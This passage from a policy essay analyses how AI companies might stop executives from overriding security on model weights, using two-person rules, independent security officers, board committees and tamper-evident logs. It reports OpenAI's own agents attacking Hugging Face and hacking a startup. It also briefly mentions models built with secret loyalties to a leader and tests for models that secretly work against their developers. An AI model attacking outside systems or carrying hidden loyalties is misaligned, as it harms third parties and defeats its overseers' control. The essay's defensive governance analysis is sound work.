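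An AI company that applies two-person rules only to its staff has the same arrangement with less reason for it, because no rival can destroy the company in half an hour and voters didn't elect its chief executive. A disciplined chain of approvals below the chief executive might even make a bad order more likely to succeed, since everyone in the chain would be checking that the order was authentic. A two-person rule for leaders has to include someone who can reject a genuine order from the chief executive.

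### Who may change the rule

A leader who can't get past a two-person rule may be able to rewrite it. Under what NIST calls discretionary access control, people with access to information may also be able to pass it on, give others their privileges or change the rules. Mandatory access control prevents all of this and applies the same policy to everyone it covers. It suits model weights better, but NIST also lets organisations exempt named "subjects" from its limits. If the chief executive can add to these exemptions, the control is no longer mandatory in practice.

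Anyone who can change a multi-person rule alone can bypass it. Suppose copying the weights needs four keys out of five, but one administrator can edit the list of key holders. That administrator could put four allies on the list and so control the decision alone. Changing the threshold, the list of holders or the software that enforces them should therefore need at least as many approvals as copying the weights. Without this, it would be hard to meet Forethought's call, mentioned earlier, for security that holds against senior executives.

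A waiting period also helps. If a change takes effect only after two weeks, and every key holder hears about it on the first day, an outside holder has time to alert the board. The same delay should apply when the company replaces a holder, in case a leader is removing someone who refused to approve a change. Records of approvals, covered in a later section, would help expose such a replacement.

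A company can go further and make a commitment that nobody can reverse. Apple uses hardware security modules to protect the information that lets customers recover their saved passwords. Changing the software on those modules requires special administration cards, which Apple says it has destroyed. If so, no employee could carry out an executive's order to weaken the modules. RAND recommends a related measure at SL5, where nobody may have an alternative way of retrieving an encryption key.

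A company that destroys its administration cards to make a commitment irreversible can't repair a flaw in the devices' software. The commitment also covers only the equipment already installed, because the company can still buy new devices and issue new cards. Outsiders have to take the company's word that it destroyed every card, unless someone they trust witnessed it.

At an AI company, the method would suit a finished model in storage better than one in daily use, which engineers must keep moving and updating. Losing the keys could also mean losing the model. A company could reduce that risk by giving keys to enough spare holders and destroying only the means of changing how many holders must agree.

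### Delay and emergencies

The most common objection to two-person rules is that they slow people down. STIG Viewer (2012), a site that republishes American military security guidance, acknowledges that getting the second approval can cause delays. It says organisations typically reserve dual authorisation for specific functions that need extra assurance.

Few actions at an AI company need a two-person rule. Applying one to every use of a model would be unworkable, and approvers who face a hundred requests a day soon stop reading them. Copying the weights to another data centre is rare and already involves contracts, equipment and a long file transfer, so an independent check that takes one more day would add little delay. If a launch can't wait a day, the leader should have made the security decision earlier.

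Two-person rules are harder to apply in real emergencies. Under an older version of NIST's dual authorisation entry, which Tenable reproduces, organisations do not require a second approval when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. Under the current version, they consider the risk that dual authorisation would pose in such a situation. The new wording is better for model weights because it doesn't suggest that calling something an emergency automatically removes the rule.

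Companies can also plan so that fewer emergencies require an exception. For example, a company with an approved backup elsewhere has less reason to copy the weights in a hurry if a data centre catches fire. One person should be able to stop a transfer, cut a connection or withdraw someone's access without waiting, since those actions make the weights safer and the company can usually reverse them. Only starting the transfer or restoring the access should require two people. Published safety frameworks don't always follow this pattern. Carlucci and colleagues found a named official with authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but no counterpart with authority to restrict it.

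For the remaining cases, a company can provide break-glass access, which lets an employee declare an emergency and get in without the usual approval. The system immediately alerts other people, records everything the employee does, and closes the access after a short time. Someone then reviews whether the emergency was real. NIST's nearest equivalent is an "audited override", which organisations allow only for specified roles under specified conditions.

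NIST's examples of such conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical missions or business functions. An ambitious leader could claim that a rival's product launch threatens critical business functions. It is safer to list events that other people can confirm, such as a fire or a network intrusion. If staff use break-glass access every week, it has become the normal procedure. NIST also includes emergency accounts among the types that organisations may wish to prohibit because of the added risk.

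Break-glass access makes people answer for their actions afterwards, which is adequate when the company can undo the damage, such as when an engineer restarts a server and the reviewer disagrees. But a review can't bring back a copy of the weights that has left the company, and a leader recruited by a foreign state may not be around to answer questions. The reviewer must also be someone the leader can't dismiss.

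Even an immediate alert may come too late. At one gigabit per second, a thief would copy more than a fifth of a two-terabyte model in an hour. RAND's researchers warn that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, depending on the model's design. Break-glass access should therefore never allow anyone to send weights to a destination the company hasn't already approved, or to raise the cap on outgoing data.

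## Security officers who report to the board

Two-person rules and break-glass access both depend on someone the leader can't punish for objecting. At an AI company the security officer is the obvious choice, but often works for the chief executive. The usual proposal is to have the officer report to the board instead, which achieves little if the chief executive still sets the officer's pay or can dismiss them.

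### Five parts of independence

Someone with a company's governance documents and employment contracts can check five things:

- Appointment and removal: whether the chief executive can choose or dismiss the officer without the board's consent.
- Pay and budget: whether the chief executive can cut the officer's bonus, staff or tools.
- Reporting: whether the officer has a right to speak to directors without other executives in the room.
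- Refusal: whether the officer can stop an action, such as copying the model weights, or can only advise against it.
- Going outside: whether the officer may take a concern to a regulator, and whether the law protects an officer who does.

A security officer's powers and protections depend on each other. An officer who can refuse requests but has no staff can't investigate them and has to guess. An officer who briefs the directors every quarter may soften the briefing if the chief executive decides their bonus a week later. Protection from removal matters most, because an executive can override an objection by replacing the officer who made it. That protection should cover reassignment as well as dismissal.

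### Four existing models

Regulators in other fields have written rules for officers who sometimes have to tell management no. In the table below, 2 means the rules protect that aspect of the officer's independence from the chief executive, 1 means they partly protect it, and 0 means they leave it to management. The scores are judgements about the rules as written, and individual companies may do better or worse.

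| Part | Facility security officer (US defence contractors) | CISO (New York financial firms) | Data protection officer (EU) | Quality assurance (US nuclear plants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pay and budget | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Going outside | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The facility security officer, described earlier, is appointed by the senior management official, who is often the chief executive. But only the supervising agency can approve a departure from the rules on classified material, so an officer who objects to a waiver can point out that the chief executive has no power to grant it. Contractors under foreign ownership sometimes must also set up a security committee of the board, whose chair has to agree before management appoints or replaces the officer. Requiring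 the chair's agreement would raise the first score to 2, and an AI company could adopt that rule without waiting for a law.

Under New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other licensed financial firms (23 NYCRR Part 500), a firm needs written approval from its chief information security officer (CISO) to replace a required control, such as multi-factor login or the encryption of stored data, with a different protection. The CISO must review the substitute at least once a year. The CISO also reports to the board in writing at least annually, and the board must confirm that management has provided enough resources. Each year the firm's highest-ranking executive and the CISO both sign a statement telling the regulator whether the firm complied. The signature requirement gives the CISO some leverage, but the rule doesn't prevent the firm from replacing a CISO who won't sign.

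The EU's data protection officer is in nearly the opposite position, with strong job protection but very little power. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do the work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and deals with the regulator. But the officer only advises, and the organisation can ignore the advice. An employer can also cite another reason for dismissing the officer. Germany narrows this gap by requiring just cause for dismissal, a rule the EU's Court of Justice allowed in 2022.

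Nuclear quality assurance is the best model for preventing security overrides caused by haste, which vetting mostly misses. Appendix B to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations requires the people who check a plant's quality to have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to find problems and see them fixed, including independence from cost and schedule when those conflict with safety. The plant's owner can designate hold points, stages at which work stops until an inspector consents to continue. A separate rule forbids the owner from retaliating against staff who take safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI company could set a hold point before it first copies its weights to any new site, with the security officer as the inspector.

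All four models ordinarily let management choose the officer. This is workable because a regulator backs each one and can inspect and punish. An AI company that copied only the models' wording would have an officer with nobody outside the company to turn to. California's SB 53 helps a little by protecting employees who handle catastrophic risk and report serious dangers to the authorities.

### Whether the reporting line changes results

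There is little good evidence that changing whom the CISO reports to makes a company more secure. The most quoted figures come from a survey that the accounting firm PwC ran with the magazines *CIO* and *CSO* in the mid-2010s. In that survey, companies whose CISO reported to the chief information officer had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than companies whose CISO reported to the chief executive.

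Respondents estimated their own losses, and the survey recorded an association at one point in time. Companies that give their CISO a senior position may also spend more on security, which could explain the difference. The survey shows, at most, that a CISO does better under the chief executive than under the head of IT, so it isn't evidence about overrides, in which the chief executive is the one overruling security.

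It is hard to test directly whether an independent security officer reduces serious thefts, because such thefts are rare. Suppose that 1% of companies suffer one in a given year and that an independent officer would halve that rate. A researcher would need about 4,700 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The five leading AI companies would take nearly 2,000 years to supply enough data for both groups, so the argument for an independent officer has to rely on reasoning about incentives and on individual cases.

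### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's main safety policy covers what the company must do before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 the company announced that it would rewrite the policy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company was still applying the existing policy, last updated in April 2025, to its newest model.

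Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and decides what resources the work gets. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

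The group would score 0 on appointment, budget and refusal. But OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who went against the group would therefore leave a record that staff could find.

The chief executive also decides on changes to the framework, after the group reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation. One person can therefore both accept a risk under the rules and change the rules. OpenAI is stricter about one kind of change. It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if it publicly acknowledges doing so and stays more protective than the rival. It does not promise to announce each time the chief executive accepts a risk against the group's advice.

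OpenAI requires regular outside audits of its security controls and expects several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Management oversees the security programme, and reports on how well the controls work go to the company's leadership. This arrangement suits a company worried about theft, but if the chief executive has weakened a control, the report on that weakness goes to the chief executive.

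OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet Californian and European law, and described its older framework as still the foundation of its approach. In the new document, the company says it protects unreleased weights with multi-party approval and detailed logs, but it does not specify who the approvers are. The CISO is one of several officials who may propose changes to the document, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days. This is a weaker check than requiring the committee's approval, though publication prevents OpenAI from keeping material changes secret.

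### What OpenAI's board committee can stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee originally included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The Verge reported at the time that the committee would have authority to delay model launches over safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved the committee's power to halt a release. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used that power.

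The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility" into the company's processes and lets it review decisions and demand reports. The full board may reverse a decision. Reversal works for a product launch, which the company can postpone or withdraw, but the committee needs to hear about an order to transfer weights before anyone carries it out. OpenAI's published frameworks do not require anyone to tell the committee about a transfer or an exception in advance.

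The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents tested the framework, which requires extra protection during development for any model that reaches "Critical", its highest danger level. According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several outside experts thought the models had plainly reached it. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review of the incident.

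The definition of Critical is vague enough for both sides to make a case. To qualify, a model must find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack met that test. A similar dispute arose in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Critics said OpenAI had skipped a required safeguard, and the company replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Under the framework, the chief executive interprets the rule and so can decide whether it applies, with advice from people the chief executive appointed. An independent officer would add most here, because a leader who settles a doubtful definition in the company's favour does not need to break or change the rule.

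OpenAI did stop work later that summer. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, who said teams could not proceed until their training runs met tougher requirements, however long that took. So an executive can halt work when the rest of management agrees. It is unclear from this case what would have happened if Altman had wanted the runs to continue.

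Glaese had only recently taken charge of safety. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report from July, OpenAI put its safety department under her after the department's head, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety staff a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. He may be right, and closeness to the work is an advantage, but the same executive now answers for both research progress and the safety objections that might slow it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a related dispute. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains.

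OpenAI's newer statements leave the chief executive's role largely intact. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI is writing a framework to make this a rule. The requirement could become a hold point like those in nuclear plants if someone other than the project's leaders judges whether the documents are good enough. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described risk determinations that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the committee's oversight. The word "may" leaves management free to skip the review.

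### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision on Risk Reports with the responsible scaling officer, and the board must approve changes to the safety policy. Anthropic's chief executive therefore has less formal power to rewrite safety rules than OpenAI's, provided the board is willing to reject changes.

How much the second person adds depends on their independence. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder understands the models thoroughly and is harder to intimidate than a junior employee. But Kaplan has much the same stake in the company's success as the chief executive, and because he is chief science officer, he is to some extent assessing his own work when he assesses the risks of new models.

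In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, found the same ambiguity in the 2025 version of the policy. They could not tell whether the officer belonged to the "first line", which makes decisions, or the "second line", which challenges them. They still rated Anthropic highest of twelve companies for having an executive risk officer at all. They also praised its promises to let staff report breaches anonymously to that officer and to create a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct.

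Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is separate from its CISO, and the scaling officer's published duties mostly concern whether a model is safe to train or release. An order to copy weights to a new site might reach the scaling officer through a contract review, or might not reach them at all.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading companies publish less about who decides. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

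Google DeepMind said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to its framework, but did not make clear whether those bodies advise or control. Meta clearly set out who decides whether a model can go ahead and by what criteria, but had no internal audit of the process and no formal challenge to management. xAI was vague about how it makes those decisions and had no structured way of reporting risks to senior management or the board. None of the three earned a meaningful score for having an executive risk officer. The scores describe documents from 2025, and some of these companies have probably improved since.

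The scores are based on written commitments, whether or not anyone follows them. OpenAI received 90% for board oversight because its committee can demand reports and its board can reverse decisions, and 50% for challenge to management because leadership can bypass the advisory group. A company could score well with a committee that never met, and Google may have strong internal checks that it doesn't describe. Still, an outsider reading these frameworks could not predict who, if anyone, would stop an improper order at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

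### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

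The companies agreed to four layers of controls. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. Finally, each company will designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" (quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*). The committee will oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

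The fourth layer lets the people who run the controls report to directors, which is one part of independence. It is also an improvement for companies with no board committee overseeing risk. Stelling and colleagues found board-level risk oversight at only three of the twelve companies they studied, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were not among the three.

The Accord lacks the other four parts. Its four layers give the committee no say in who leads the internal team, what the team earns or whether an executive may overrule it. The committee deals with problems after somebody has identified them, so it has no right to approve an order in advance. The layers don't mention exceptions or orders from executives. They don't mention the theft of model weights either, since the controls are mainly about what models do. A company could keep every promise in the Accord while its chief executive sent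 the weights to an unreviewed data centre.

The Accord, read generously, would cover some overrides. If a chief executive switched off the monitoring of a training run, the internal team should notice that a control had stopped working and report it to the committee. This safeguard depends largely on whether the team dares to report, and on what "independent" means for directors at a company whose founder controls the board. The published Accord does not define the term.

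The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Business Standard points out that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Congress is already considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which covers corporate governance and independent evaluation.

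The third layer has produced the first visible results. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors and said their work supported the company's commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which include testing whether models secretly work against their developers and examining how OpenAI monitors its largest training run. None of the tasks concerns executives' decisions. The announcement came as California sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth ahead of safety.

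### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board once had about as much formal power over its chief executive as a board can have, because it governed a non-profit that controlled the company and no shareholders could vote the directors out. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back under a mostly new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

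Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to them as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Much of the evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted relying on second-hand information, some of which he had not checked with the people involved.

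Some of the alleged conduct resembles an override. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that Altman told Murati the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a safety board's review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he said he hadn't told Altman that. Hagey also writes that Altman claimed the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, another director, asked for proof and found it had approved only one. In a 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions.

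Altman's side also has support from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI reported the firm's conclusion that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he could have handled his disagreement with one director better, and OpenAI cited the review in rejecting Toner's criticisms. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't compare the firm's evidence with Sutskever's and Murati's.

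Whichever account is right, the directors depended on executives who worked for Altman, whose conduct they were judging. A security officer with the right to address the directors could have shown them which models the safety board had approved. If GPT-4 Turbo had needed that officer's written consent, the disagreement about what the lawyer said would hardly have mattered. A written record would also have protected Altman if he had simply misunderstood the lawyer.

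The directors also had few options short of dismissal. Removing a chief executive puts everyone's job at risk and, at OpenAI, threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Blocking one release until a review is complete risks much less, so staff and investors have less reason to fight it. But a security officer who depends on the board can lose that protection if the board is replaced, as OpenAI's was the week after the dismissal.

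### The objection to a veto

Giving the security officer a veto lets one employee stop the chief executive. The chief executive answers to the board for the company's results, but the officer answers mainly for security. Because people will blame the officer if the weights are stolen but rarely if an overcautious refusal loses a large customer, the officer will tend to refuse too often. An officer might also trade approvals for a bigger budget, or be working for a foreign state.

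The officer's power to refuse orders can be narrow enough to address most of these concerns. A refusal could suspend an order only until the independent directors decide, within two days for instance, so that the board still makes the final decision. The power could cover only a short list of actions, such as copying weights to a new site, granting exceptions to senior executives, and changing who must approve a transfer. As with two-person rules, orders that tighten security should not need anyone's consent, so that a disloyal officer can't block a security fix.

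The number of requests the officer reviews affects whether the directors take refusals seriously. Suppose, with invented figures, that the officer reviews 200 requests a year, 2 of them harmful, and refuses 90% of the harmful requests and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. That makes about 12 refusals a year, about 10 of them mistakes. The directors would soon get used to reversing the officer, and might reverse one of the two correct refusals as well. If the officer reviewed only the 20 riskiest requests, including the same 2 harmful ones, there would be about 3 refusals a year, about 2 of them correct.

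Directors can still reverse a security officer's correct refusal, particularly when the chief executive is persuasive and a launch is pending. Requiring a recorded vote, with the officer present and reasons given in writing, makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know what they were approving.

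## Audit trails of leadership decisions

An audit trail records who ordered, approved and did what, and can cover decisions that never reach the board. Like a recorded vote, it is useful only if the record survives and somebody reads it. Leaders' decisions need their own record because the logs AI companies already keep of who accesses model weights can miss them. Such a log might show that an engineer copied a file at 14:10 but omit the chief executive's phone call at 14:05.

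### The exception register

An exception register lists every occasion on which someone set aside a security rule. This entry is invented:

| Field | Entry 2026-017 |
|---|---|
| Order | Copy one model (2 terabytes) from Site A to Site B, and raise Site A's cap on outgoing data from 10 to 100 megabits per second for the transfer |
| Given by | Chief executive, by telephone to the head of infrastructure, 3 March, 14:05; signed electronically at 14:25 |
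| Rule set aside | No weights go to a site before the security team has inspected it |
| Reason | A customer launch on 9 March; the inspection ends on 12 March |
| Substitute protection | Two security engineers stay at Site B until the inspection ends |
| Approvers | The CISO refused on 3 March because nobody had checked Site B's staff; two independent directors reversed the refusal on 4 March |
| Expiry | 7 March, 12:00, when software restores the old cap |
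| Result | The transfer ran from 08:00 on 5 March to 04:30 on 7 March; the inspection found two unvetted contractors with keys to the server room, and the site took the keys back |

The head of infrastructure, who received the order, should open the entry, because the recipient has the most to lose if the leader later denies giving it. NIST's non-repudiation control addresses such denials by requiring evidence that a particular person took an action, such as approving a request or signing a contract. An electronic signature can provide this evidence. It also protects the leader, since an engineer can't invent an order that needs the leader's signature. But it wouldn't reveal that a chief executive had signed under blackmail.

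Companies are most likely to leave the last line blank, because by then the launch is over. In this example, the last line shows that the CISO's objection was sound, which is the most useful fact in the entry. The directors should know that before they reverse the next refusal.

The register should also include changes to the security policy and to the list of approvers, since a leader can make either change to avoid needing an exception. If it also records refusals, a reader can check whether a new approver soon agreed to something their predecessor had refused.

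### Making changes to the log visible

An administrator who can edit the register can change the record of past decisions. Tamper-evident logging reveals such edits but doesn't prevent them. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function there is no known practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint.

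1. The computer calculates the fingerprint of the first entry from the entry's text and an agreed starting value.
2. It calculates each later fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. In symbols, h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i), where H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry number i.
3. It sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the leader's authority, such as an outside auditor.
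4. To check the log, a reviewer recalculates every fingerprint from the beginning and compares the last one with the outsider's copy.

This can be followed by hand with a toy hash function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the starting value is 10, and three entries each record how many terabytes one exception allowed out of the company. Someone later changes the second entry from 8 to 2.

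| Entry | Original | Fingerprint | Altered | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 × 10 + 2 = 72 | 2 | 72 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 × 72 + 8 = 512, so 12 | 2 | 7 × 72 + 2 = 506, so 06 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 × 12 + 1 = 85 | 1 | 7 × 6 + 1 = 43 |

The forger can recalculate the later fingerprints to make the altered log internally consistent, but that log ends in 43, and the outsider holds 85. If the outsider also kept the first entry's fingerprint, 72, which still matches, the reviewer knows that the change came after that entry. The fingerprints don't reveal the original entry, so the company also needs a copy of the log somewhere else.

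With the toy function, a forger could avoid detection by also changing the third entry to 43, which brings the last fingerprint back to 85. Cryptographers design real hash functions to make such compensating changes impractical to find.

A leader can still have someone change or remove any entry written since the last deposit. If the computer sends a fingerprint once a day, a bad entry can be deleted the same afternoon. Sending one after every entry shortens this window, takes very little computation, and reveals practically nothing to the outsider. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents the outsider from guessing what an entry says and checking the guess against the fingerprint.

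NIST recommends keeping audit records on a physically different system from the one under audit, so that someone who takes control of one doesn't automatically control the other. It also suggests write-once media, such as recordable discs that can't be erased. Tapes with a write-protection switch don't count. NIST's dual authorisation for moving or deleting records, described earlier, protects only what has already been logged. A company should also require dual authorisation to switch logging off, because someone who could do that alone could prevent records from being made.

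NIST also warns that people with privileged access to a system may interfere with an audit of their own conduct, and suggests giving only some of them control of the logging. The warning is about administrators, but an executive who can order an administrator to stop the logging poses the same problem. The people who run the log should therefore report to someone other than the executives whose orders it records.

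Fingerprints can also detect changed weights. The company logs the fingerprint of a finished model and recalculates it before using the model. If anyone has altered even one weight, the two fingerprints differ. This would expose a leader who had secretly substituted a version loyal to them, but not one who had built in the loyalty before the company took the fingerprint. Forethought recommends examining the training data and code for secret loyalties as well as the model, and fingerprints of those files would let auditors confirm that they had the ones the company used. Fingerprints can't reveal theft, because a perfect copy has the same fingerprint as the original.

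### What logs miss

Some orders leave no technical trace. For example, a chief executive can weaken security by telling an investigator in conversation to leave a certain contractor alone. The company depends on the recipient to record such orders. When an order requires a technical action, such as copying weights or raising a cap, the company can set the system to require a register number first, so that even a spoken order needs an entry.

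A dispute at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a US labour agency, illustrates how hard it is to reconstruct events without records. Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025) contains a sworn declaration by Daniel Berulis, an engineer at the agency. Berulis said that in March 2025 an IT manager relayed an instruction by telephone to give visiting staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, accounts with the highest level of access and to keep no logs or records of creating them. He said he needed approval and a stated reason to get his own highest level of access, which lasted an hour at most.

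He said that over the following days he found a gap in the records, a monitoring tool switched off, and signs that about 10 gigabytes had left the agency's systems. He didn't know which files had left or where they went.

The agency rejected this account. According to MPR News' *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025), a spokesman said DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and an investigation had found no breach. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later examined sign-in logs, but only from 16 April to 25 July 2025, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the agency's inspector general. GAO found that DOGE staff had not logged in during that period, according to a summary by Legis1. That doesn't show what happened in March, and the inspector general had not published findings when GAO reported.

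The records that could have settled the dispute were missing, according to Berulis. Most of his evidence came from elsewhere, including a firewall's count of outgoing traffic and cloud bills that rose 8% in a month with no new equipment to explain it. An AI company should likewise have different people keep records of the same events, so that a leader who has one log switched off leaves a visible mismatch with the others. A cloud provider's own traffic figures are useful because the AI company's chief executive can't order the provider's staff to change them.

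A complete log is also useless if everyone who reads it works for the leader whose orders it records. NIST recommends analysing the full text of administrators' commands on a separate system, which prevents tampering but doesn't determine who receives the results. The results should go to the security officer and at least one person the chief executive can't dismiss. AI tools that search logs for suspicious behaviour have a similar weakness, since whoever writes a tool's instructions can tell it to ignore certain people.

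### Detection and speed

A reviewer can stop a theft only by reading the log before the theft ends. Transferring two terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, and about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second.

If someone reviews the log once a day, at least one review will fall within the 44-hour transfer, so the reviewer can catch it before it ends. The chance that a review falls within the 27-minute transfer is about 2%.

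Even with the slower transfer, a daily review may come too late. After 24 hours, 54% of the file has been transferred. A thief may need only a quarter of the weights, the share that RAND's researchers thought might be enough, and would have that in about 11 hours. A daily review would fall within those 11 hours less than half the time.

A company can use these figures to set its cap on outgoing data. A cap of about 46 megabits per second would keep a thief from getting a quarter of a two-terabyte model between daily reviews. If nobody reads the log from Friday until Monday, the cap has to be about 15 megabits per second. Both caps work only if the reviewer notices the transfer and stops it at once.

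Logs can therefore deter leaders and prove what they did, but they prevent a transfer only when the company combines them with a limit or a delay. If an order to raise the cap takes effect 48 hours after its entry in the register, the security officer and the outside directors can read the entry before the weights leave the company. Software that blocks any transfer without a register entry acts faster, but it would allow a transfer whose entry gave a false reason.

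How well a log deters a leader likely depends on the leader's motive. Someone who plans to flee abroad with the weights has little reason to care about it. A leader in a hurry may care more, because having to sign a written reason for skipping an inspection gives them a moment to think about how it will read after a theft.

### How financial auditors look for overrides

Financial auditors already assume that managers can override controls. The main international auditing standard on fraud, the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires them to treat management override as a fraud risk in every audit, however low they judge the risk to be at a particular company. It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The PCAOB, which oversees audits of listed companies in the US, explains in its counterpart standard, *AS 2401*, that managers can order employees to commit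 fraud or ask for their help while the controls appear to work normally.

Both standards prescribe tests of journal entries (the individual records that make up a company's accounts), of estimates and of unusual transactions. Each has an equivalent in security:

| Financial test | Warning signs | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Journal entries | Entries made by people who seldom make them, at the end of a period, with little explanation or in rarely used accounts | List every permission change, cap change and copy of the weights; pick those made by unusual people, just before a launch or without a reason; compare them with the register |
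| Estimates, such as how much customers will fail to pay | Past estimates that turned out wrong in the direction that suited management | Compare what leaders predicted when they asked for exceptions with what happened |
| Unusual transactions | No clear business purpose, needless complexity or hidden ties to the other party | For each new site, partner or private copy of a model, read the contract, ask why it needed the weights and find out who owns the partner |

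The first test depends on a complete list, because an auditor who picks entries only from the register will never find an unregistered exception. At FTX, comparing the register with the software could have revealed the exemption for Alameda. Financial auditors often neglect this step. *Audit Focus* (2025), from the audit regulator PCAOB, reports that the regulator's staff keep finding many faults in the testing of journal entries. Some auditors of smaller listed companies did not check whether their list of entries was complete. Others identified entries that met their own criteria for suspicion but tested none of them.

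For the second test, suppose leaders asked for 20 exceptions last year and promised each would last 30 days. If 10 ended early and 10 late, the promises were merely imprecise. If 18 ran past 30 days, the directors should doubt the next such promise, even if every leader was sincere. Comparing promised and actual durations is one of the few ways to detect habitual haste from records.

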